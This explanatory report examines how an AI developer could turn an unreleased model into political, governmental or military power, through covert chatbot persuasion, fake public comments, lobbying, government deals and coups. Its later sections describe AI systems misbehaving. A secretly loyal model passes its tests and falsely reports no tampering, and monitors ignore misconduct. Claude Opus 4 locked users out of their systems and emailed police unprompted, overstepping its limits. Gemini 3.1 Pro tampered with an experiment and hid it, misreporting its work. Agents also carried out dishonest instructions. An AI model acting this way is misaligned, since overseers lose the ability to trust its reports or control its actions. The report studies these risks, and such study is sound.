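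Nobody has published a comparable test of an unreleased model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that, among released models, Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. Being ahead in general capability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to have an unusually persuasive model.

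Tests may also miss some of what models can do. Linch notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that published studies lag behind the newest models and that ethical rules limit what researchers can try. But Linch gives more weight to AI's small visible effect on the world, and judges that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general.

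### Slanting a chatbot that people already use

The developer of a popular chatbot already has people talking to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' views. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

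The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The covert chatbot's effect may have been small partly because people rarely mentioned the policy, and it had to wait until they did. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues asked 935 US voters to discuss the presidential candidates with models that had no instructions to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. A developer could make its chatbot bring up politics more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

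A one-point change could still matter if enough people used the chatbot. Suppose it has 2 million users among a state's voters, and half of them oppose a policy that the developer supports. Persuading 1% of that half would change 10,000 minds about the policy. If one in ten of those people also switched candidates, the margin would change by 2,000 votes. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, when the margin was 537 votes, but not in Wisconsin in 2020, when it was about 20,700. The experiment measured opinions of one policy, not votes, so the one-in-ten rate is a guess.

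Crude slanting of a chatbot's answers is easy to spot. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

Outsiders can look for subtler slants by asking many questions. If a balanced chatbot would favour each side in half of its answers, a result in which 60% of 400 answers favoured one side is very unlikely to be chance. But models also pick up political leanings from their training data, so a developer could plausibly blame the data for a deliberate slant. A tester would also miss a slant that appeared only in answers to certain users, such as undecided voters in a close district.

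Users' trust in a model is a poor guide to whether it is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Those who heard the model argue for the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard it argue against. Later corrections reversed the effect on their beliefs. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies, but a developer can remove that restriction from its own models.

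A developer can also influence politics by deciding what its models won't do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest rely on the same few models, the suppliers can tilt the contest by choosing which positions those models will argue for. Campaigners would notice an outright refusal but would find it much harder to prove that a model had written one side a slightly weaker speech.

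### Imitating grassroots opinion

Lawmakers pay attention to letters from constituents, which gives companies a reason to fake them. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could do this. They sent about 32,000 letters on six issues to roughly 7,200 US state legislators. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote some of the letters and people wrote the rest. On three issues, legislators replied to both kinds at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they replied to the AI's letters about 2 percentage points less often.

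The experiment showed that even a 2020 model could get a lawmaker's office to reply. It didn't measure whether anyone changed a vote. There seems to be no comparable experiment with current models, but there has been at least one real campaign. In June 2025, the air-quality board for much of Southern California voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had organised the comments using CiviClick, an AI advocacy platform. When officials contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they hadn't written any. The industry was also lobbying openly, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

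People can fake public comments without AI. In 2017, the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for 8.5 million of them, and one college student for 7.7 million. A better model adds variety because it can give every invented person a different argument and style.

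In November 2026, the campaign group The Midas Project exposed two influence operations that more varied wording wouldn't have hidden. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts that sided with Nvidia, which Huang runs, in the argument over selling AI chips to China. Investigators spotted some of them because their posts were nearly identical, but they also linked the network to an earlier Israeli influence operation. Nvidia said it was still trying to identify the source, and there is no evidence that it ordered the posts.

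Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who were probably earning money for sharing articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Nearly all of these posts lacked any label. The investigator found them because their links all passed through the same tracking service, which a marketing firm appeared to use to count clicks. Better-written posts with the same links would have been just as traceable.

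Covert AI persuasion can go unnoticed. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Over several months, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as people such as a trauma counsellor. Linch reports that the accounts changed more minds than 98% of the forum's human users. The forum found out only because the researchers told its moderators. However, few places on the internet have so many people asking to be persuaded.

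### What lobbying buys besides words

Most of a lobbyist's value isn't in the text they write. The table gives a rough judgement of what an unreleased model could replace.

| What lobbyists provide | Could a better model provide it? |
|---|---|
| Draft laws, briefings and testimony | Yes, in any quantity |
| Knowledge of procedure and voting records | Mostly, since much of it is public |
| Knowledge of what lawmakers want in private | Only what people tell the developer |
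| Access to lawmakers | No |
| Trust | No, because people build it over years |
| Money for campaigns | Only by earning it elsewhere |

Access to lawmakers is valuable. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that US lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their income when that senator left office, even though their skills and knowledge hadn't changed. In a 2016 study by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described its members as donors rather than as constituents.

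Good drafting still matters, especially to lawmakers with few staff. In 2019, a *USA Today* investigation found that US state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from texts that companies and interest groups had written. More than 2,100 became law. An AI model could write a version for every state, find the committee most likely to pass it, and predict each opponent's objections. Human lobbyists would then present the work under their own names. Lobbying registers show what a company pays its lobbyists, but not which AI model they used.

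A better model would therefore be most useful to a developer that already had lobbyists with good contacts. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such lobbyists. As in trading, though, the developer would gain only from abilities that released models lack.

### What open spending achieved in 2026

AI companies and their backers already spend heavily on politics, so an unreleased model would have to give a developer more influence than that money already buys. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, both records, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

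These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent less in those six months than it took in during an average half hour of the third quarter. Money evidently does not limit a developer's lobbying, which suggests that a model that did the same work more cheaply would change little.

Far more money went into the elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors before November's vote. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. It equals about 5% of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent on congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

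The AI industry was divided over regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposed strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the groups supported lost, including in South Carolina, where they had made their biggest bet of the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans did badly across the country, so we can't tell from the results how the same candidates would have done without the money.

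Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the super PACs changed tactics after their spending drew a backlash from both parties. Avoiding such a backlash is one reason a developer might want to hide its influence, even if it had no special model to protect. The cryptocurrency industry dealt with a similar problem in 2024 by funding advertisements that rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, and most of the candidates it supported won.

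Tadepalli doubts that AI's own persuasive powers had a large effect on the vote. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, Tadepalli reports, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in important races. This is fairly weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements don't test how well AI persuades in conversation. The results also don't show what unreleased models could do, because the campaigns didn't have them.

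### Would the losers notice?

Some sceptics argue that nobody could secretly use persuasion to shift power on a large scale. Parties, companies and officials watch their position closely, and a group that suddenly began losing power would look for the cause. A subtle campaign might help a politician, but it couldn't turn an unlikely candidate into a favourite without becoming obvious.

Whether that is right depends on how close the contest already is. Suppose secret help multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by ten, an enormous effect. That would raise a 0.1% chance of winning to only about 1%, but it would raise a 50% chance to about 91%, and few people would find that victory strange.

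Much smaller effects could decide a close vote among lawmakers. Suppose a bill needs six of ten undecided lawmakers, each of whom has a 50% chance of voting for it. The bill has a 38% chance of passing. If better briefings and timing raised each lawmaker's chance to 60%, the bill's chance would rise to 63%, and none of the ten votes would look suspicious.

The pattern would emerge slowly. Suppose an observer initially put the odds that the developer had secret help at 1 to 1,000 and looked only at whether such bills passed. The observer would need to see about 52 of them to reach even odds, and Congress might not hold that many close votes on AI in a decade. However, no experiment has shown that AI advice can move lawmakers by 10 points. Opponents could also put more effort into the next fight without knowing why they had lost, as Germany did in the Mediterranean.

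The easiest officials to influence would be those who already ask a chatbot for advice on their decisions. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. If a developer slanted its chatbot's advice to one such official, researchers testing the public version might see nothing unusual, and only the official and the developer would have a record of the conversation.

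## What could a developer gain from governments and armed forces?

A developer that wants something from a government can offer something in return, so it doesn't have to manipulate officials. Governments control things that investors can't supply, such as permission to export chips, and a developer with an unreleased model may have abilities that no other supplier can match.

A developer that makes a deal with a government can hide its model from the public but seldom from the government, which will usually want to see what it is getting. The deal also draws the attention of the government, the only partner that could take the model by force. Governments have the stronger position for now. A developer could gain military power of its own only if armed forces came to rely on autonomous weapons, or if the developer could build an army of machines itself.

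### What each side can offer

| The developer offers | What the government has to see | What the public might see |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to a model | The model at work, or its test results | Nothing, if the government classifies the arrangement |
| Exclusive access | Evidence that the model beats its rivals | At most, that the developer has nothing new on sale |
| A warning, such as news of a security flaw | The flaw, but not necessarily the model that found it | Official advice to fix it |
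| Intelligence reports or strategic advice | The results, and enough about their source to trust them | Nothing, unless someone leaks |
| Models for military planning or weapons | The model, which the armed force will want to test | Often a contract and its maximum value |

The developer reveals least when it supplies findings instead of access to its models. But an intelligence agency might distrust a company that wouldn't explain how it knew something, as the French distrusted American estimates in 1944. A private demonstration would help, as it does with investors, who can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it (Arrow's paradox).

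Government contracts bring a developer money and a place on classified networks. Governments can also provide land and electricity. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites for AI data centres. A 1958 law lets US agencies promise to cover contractors' liability for unusually hazardous work. Government limits on a developer's rivals may be worth more than any of these. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which holds back American developers' Chinese competitors.

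A government can also help a developer keep its work secret. Once a project is classified, staff who reveal it can go to prison, which is a stronger deterrent than an employment contract. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor not to disclose a patent application. A developer in a classified programme would have a legal duty to hide its model, and only a few officials would know enough to question the developer.

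### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

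That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law hadn't anticipated how much AI could learn about Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

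Anthropic refused. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Anthropic could afford to lose the agreement, since $200 million was little more than a day's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The department's main leverage was its power over Anthropic's other customers, many of which also work for the military. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

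But the department also needed Claude. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities" in the February meeting, though he added that he had many other suppliers. On March 4, the day after he formally designated Anthropic a risk, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The department gave itself until about September 1 to remove Claude. In June, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The move was still unfinished on September 11, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Replacing one supplier had already taken more than six months, even with three others available.

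Two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority considered Anthropic's actions, not its motives. On that reading, a supplier with no hostile intent can count as a risk if it enforces contract terms that the department considers too restrictive. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the government could use the ruling to coerce other suppliers.

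In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. But a developer's legal protection may be weakest in wartime. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

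The lawsuits also made a private negotiation public. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes messages between Amodei and the under secretary from a court filing. A secret bargain is much more likely to stay secret while both sides are satisfied.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits partly through its own technical safeguards. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI revised the agreement within days, after criticism from the public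 and its staff.

The timing gave OpenAI some leverage, because the department was about to lose a supplier it had relied on for classified work. But the department could turn to Google or xAI, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused the department's terms. OpenAI published only excerpts of the contract at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell how far its terms differed from those Anthropic had wanted.

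OpenAI also benefited from the government's action against its rival Anthropic, but there is no evidence that OpenAI asked for it. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation, and some of its employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Government access to restricted models

Anthropic regained some leverage in April by offering something no other supplier had. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving any outsider access to Claude Mythos Preview, and later let government partners use the model. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. News reports around then said that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying Mythos. If so, one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's most restricted model while another was removing the company's older ones.

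In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was still "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. A developer that loses one agency's support can look for another that wants its model.

To gain this leverage, Anthropic had to reveal what Mythos could do. A developer that briefs a government also loses some control over when the public finds out, as happened with December's cryptographic weaknesses.

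### Data centres in the Gulf

Gulf states have energy, land and money, but their AI projects depend on American chips, which need a US export licence. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI joined a 1-gigawatt project there called Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The UAE also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

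The US government had the most leverage because OpenAI and G42 needed its permission to fill the site with advanced chips. In November 2025 it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that the company met security and reporting rules.

A host government gains leverage over the developer once a site is running, because it controls the site's land and electricity. A developer could reduce this risk by serving ordinary customers from foreign sites and keeping its unreleased models at home.

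Investment can also bring influence. In a July 2025 memo published by *Wired*, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf, although he disliked the idea of enriching dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

There is no public evidence that any Gulf state was shown an unreleased model as part of these deals. Satellite pictures make a gigawatt data centre easy to spot, but they can't show which model it is running.

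### Could a developer control military force?

A supplier can influence a war without commanding any troops, by withholding a service that one side needs. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink internet service to the waters near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships with sea drones. His control of Starlink didn't let him direct the drones at targets himself.

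Davidson and colleagues describe how a developer might gain enough force to overthrow a government. It could supply a military with systems that have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve their stated purpose. These systems would pass their tests and obey ordinary orders until that person or group called on them. The developer wouldn't have to make the weapons itself, because if defence contractors used its AI to design them, that AI could insert the loyalty.

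The developer could instead hack military systems already in use, disabling some and commanding others. It would have to seize many at once, which would be easier if they shared the same flaws. They might share flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry.

The developer could instead build its own armed force. Davidson and colleagues think a company is less likely to assemble a secret army from the start than to build factories and robots for ordinary business and convert them to weapons production when the government tries to break it up.

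| Route | What the developer would need | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalties | Widespread autonomous weapons, and a loyalty that survives military testing | The weapons, and any evidence that such a loyalty would survive |
| Hacking | Widespread autonomous weapons, and a large lead in hacking | The weapons, and proof that a model could seize many military systems at once |
| A private force | AI that can run factories and robots almost without people, and time to build | Both |

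The most important condition not yet met is the widespread use of weapons that can fully replace soldiers. Some drones can already find or follow a target by themselves, but armed forces still depend on people to hold territory, guard buildings and arrest opponents. Fox News reports that the US military used advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran, and that the military said humans made the final decisions. A secretly loyal model that only advised those humans could mislead them, but surrounding a parliament would still require soldiers.

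The Pentagon's current arrangements would also make a secret loyalty harder to use. Anthropic can't see, change or shut down the models it has delivered to the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department and its cloud providers also test each model before using it. A disloyal model would therefore need to contain its instructions before delivery and recognise when to act on them without the developer's help. Researchers have trained models to behave well until they see a trigger, but making one organise a coup would be far harder.

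### How much of an army is enough?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why a small force might succeed in a coup. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing their victory. If nobody objects, each soldier assumes that the others have accepted it. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 troops, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten.

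Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends, would therefore not be enough to prevent one. With three equal suppliers, a disloyal one would still control a third of the force, and the other two-thirds would have to resist rather than just refuse to join in.

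However, the historical cases may make such a coup look easier than it would be. Coups are very rare in established democracies, as Davidson acknowledges. Singh's argument also depends on soldiers believing that other soldiers support the coup. If machines seized a capital on behalf of a technology company, human soldiers would have little reason to think that their comrades supported it, and might be much more willing to fight. This objection weakens as machines replace human soldiers.

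### Who would have the upper hand?

A government can compel a developer to supply a model, prosecute its executives, or cut off its electricity and chips. It can also send armed officers into a data centre, and no developer has a comparable response.

Taking over a whole company is legally harder, at least in the United States. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and the owners got their mills back. A similar ruling would protect an AI developer less, because the government could copy every model in the developer's data centres during those eight weeks.

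Davidson and colleagues argue that governments would be slow to restrain a powerful developer because antitrust cases and new laws often take years. The Anthropic dispute suggests that a president may act without waiting for either. The government acted within three days of its ultimatum, and Lin's final ruling against the government came six months later.

A government's dependence on a supplier can make these threats less believable. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Anthropic was easier to replace than SpaceX because other developers sold similar models.

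A simple formula shows how much a government might concede to keep a supplier it already uses:

most it would concede = monthly value of the model's advantage × months until a rival catches up + cost of switching

With a lead of a few months, a developer gains more leverage by becoming hard to replace than by having the best model. Suppose its model is worth $100 million a month more to an armed force than the next best one, the lead lasts four months, and switching would cost $1 billion. The armed force should be willing to concede up to $1.4 billion. If it already had a second supplier on the same networks, switching might cost only $100 million, and it should then concede no more than $500 million.

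A supplier in Anthropic's position also can't switch off a model it has delivered. It can only refuse to provide the next one. The threat of refusal would be more serious if AI progress accelerated, because the old model would fall behind sooner.

Ignorance also weakens governments, because they can't demand a model they don't know about and may not understand one they have. One of the judges in Anthropic's case called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one developer were far ahead, there might be nobody outside it with the expertise to check its systems.

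Secrecy protects a developer less if it wants something from the state, because it can't bargain with an ability that it keeps hidden. To threaten to withhold a secret model, the developer would first have to convince the government that the model existed, and the government might then decide to seize it.

A developer would have much less to fear if the head of government were its partner. Davidson suggests that current US law might allow military robots programmed to obey the president alone. A developer that supplied them could ask for contracts, protection from prosecution and limits on its rivals in return. Davidson and colleagues want developers to guard against this by writing rules against coups into their government contracts. Such rules would give a private company some say over what an army can do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking that kind of say, which he called "veto power".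 A government could therefore object to the rules even if it did not intend to stage a coup.

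## Who inside the company would notice or object?

A company that wanted to hack a rival, trade in secret or fake public support would normally need a team of people, any of whom could refuse to help, leak the plan or testify about it later. A developer with a strong enough unreleased model could give most of the work to AI agents, so only a few people would have to know.

In experiments, AI agents have carried out dishonest instructions more often than people did, although some models have tried to report wrongdoing. The remaining human checks often depend on information that executives control. Whistleblower laws help most when a company has broken the law, but several uses of a hidden model would be legal. The best evidence may come from the records agents leave, if executives can't delete them.

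### Why secret schemes have needed people

A secret trading operation needs someone to place the orders, a lawyer to set up the companies that hold the accounts, and an accountant to record the profits. Hacking a rival takes engineers and a manager who approves their time and computing power. Davidson and colleagues write that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

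In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

People who know about a scheme don't always expose it. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Engineers had written the software and some managers knew about it, but the scheme's exposure began with outside researchers who measured the cars' exhaust on the road. One of the engineers later pleaded guilty and agreed to help prosecutors.

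AI agents can write code, draft contracts, plan trades and keep accounts, so an executive could divide a scheme among many of them without recruiting anyone. The cost might also be too small to attract attention. One model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network for about $50 of computing.

Some steps still need a person. A US patent application must name a human inventor, banks ask who owns an account, and senators expect to meet with a person. An executive could take some of these steps personally, but would then be easier to connect with the scheme.

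### How the number of people affects the risk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a formula for the chance that someone inside a secret scheme exposes it, whether deliberately or by accident. If the size of the group stays constant:

P = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of people who know, p is each person's chance of exposing the scheme in a year, and t is the number of years. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that everyone keeps the secret for a year, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one person exposes it. The exponential converts this yearly figure into the probability of exposure over t years.

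The table assumes that p is 1%.

| People who know | Exposed within four months | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 6% | 17% | 60% |
| 100 | 19% | 47% | 96% |

If AI agents replaced 95 people in a group of 100, the risk of exposure during a four-month lead would fall from 19% to about 2%. The formula behind these figures probably understates the risk for large groups. Multiplying together each person's chance of staying silent gives a 63% risk of exposure for 100 people over a year. For five people over a year, both methods give about 5%.

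The 1% figure is an assumption, and Grimes's own estimates, based on three scandals, are far lower. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for decades. A chemist at the FBI's laboratory exposed its unreliable forensic work. Grimes assumed that each scheme had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, and got values of p from about 4 to 250 in a million. At those rates, a group of 100 would have a 0.04% to 2.4% chance of exposure in a year.

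Grimes chose his inputs to make secrets look easy to keep. For the surveillance programme, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although most probably knew nothing about it. For the FBI, he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents specialised in the hair analysis that became the best-known part of the scandal. With 28 people, his method gives a p of about 0.4%, much closer to 1%. But his sample may bias his estimates of p upwards, because it contains only schemes that somebody exposed.

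Whether people talk depends heavily on whether they think the secret is wrong. If 1% of Bletchley Park's 7,000 staff had revealed each year that Britain was reading German codes, there would have been 70 leaks a year, yet Germany never found out. Bletchley's staff believed in their work, but an engineer who discovered that their employer was stealing from a competitor might not, and so might be more likely to talk.

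Even a determined objector can spend a long time complaining internally without effect. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. A developer's four-month lead could be over before an employee gave up on internal complaints and went outside the company.

### Do AI agents refuse?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) tested whether people and AI models would cheat on someone else's behalf. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them, and higher reported numbers earned the participants more money. The agents were either people, who got a bonus for doing what the instructions intended, or AI models. In a second experiment, the agents declared participants' income for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

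Human agents followed about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the four models followed about 95% in the dice experiment and 60% in the tax experiment.

In the dice experiment, three of the four models still cheated in most cases after general reminders about fairness. The most effective warning was an explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions, but someone giving dishonest orders would have no reason to include one.

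The experiments also suggest that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what they want. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a simple program's goal anywhere between accuracy and profit, about 15% chose complete honesty. An executive could similarly tell an agent to increase profits and never ask how it did.

These results are weak evidence about today's unreleased models. The stakes were a few cents, and the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to break into a rival's network.

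Some models have gone beyond refusing to help and acted against their users. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 often acted boldly when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, had the right tools and had been told to take initiative. It sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic had not set out to train it to do this.

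Later tests suggest that such behaviour is hard to predict. In a 2026 test described in *Why did my model do that*, a model had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. While reading the company's files, it found that the main client was using the product to surveil the population. In some runs the model added a warning to the email, in others it refused to continue, and in others it simply improved the email.

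Models can also resist in secret. Anthropic reported cases in which models objected to an experiment at an AI company and interfered with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the experiment so that it no longer tested what the researchers intended, let it appear to succeed, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed what they had done. Neither an executive planning something illegal nor an honest research team could be sure that such agents would cooperate.

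*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers should train their internal models to report misconduct well. AI research agents can already read a company's files and messages, and AI monitors can read the logs of what people and other agents do, so they may see evidence that no single employee sees. Their reports would need to be as strong as the evidence warrants, because people would soon ignore models that made false accusations. It also matters who receives the reports, because a model that reports an executive's misconduct only to that executive provides no check on them.

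### Should AI agents follow the law?

In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when users order them to break it. They called agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Davidson and colleagues also recommend training models to follow the law, but describe several difficulties.

Laws can be ambiguous, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about what is legal. An agent may also know much less about the situation than a human employee would. If an executive told it that a rival had agreed to a security test, it might break into the rival's network, believing this was lawful. A scheme can also be split into many requests that each look innocent. If developers made agents cautious enough to refuse all of these, the agents would be less useful for ordinary work, and executives would have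 a good excuse to remove the restriction.

Another limitation is that an agent could obey the law and still help a developer turn its lead in unreleased models into power. In the United States, a developer could probably legally trade in other companies' shares before its own announcements, collect zero-days without reporting them, and use a hidden model to plan its lobbying. A law-following agent would refuse to use one of those zero-days against a rival, but it would have no legal reason to refuse to help with those other activities.

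None of this constrains an executive who can use a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training. Developers have a legitimate reason to make these models, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to discuss hacking. Davidson and colleagues suggest making them only for particular tests, perhaps deleting them afterwards, and requiring more than one person's permission to use them. However, technical staff often retrain models as part of their research, and retraining can also remove a model's refusals.

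Davidson and colleagues also worry that such a model could give a leader the idea of seizing power. A leader who asked it how best to achieve an ambitious goal might learn that seizing power would work, and get a plan that made serious wrongdoing easy to deny.

### What a secret loyalty would add

If executives openly ordered the company's models to obey them above everyone else, staff could see the order and object. Models with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the company while serving one person. If an engineer asked such a model to look for signs of tampering, it might falsely report that there were none. AI monitors built from the same model might ignore that person's misconduct, and the model could give that person's opponents poor advice.

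There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately done this. In the closest known case, people noticed in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

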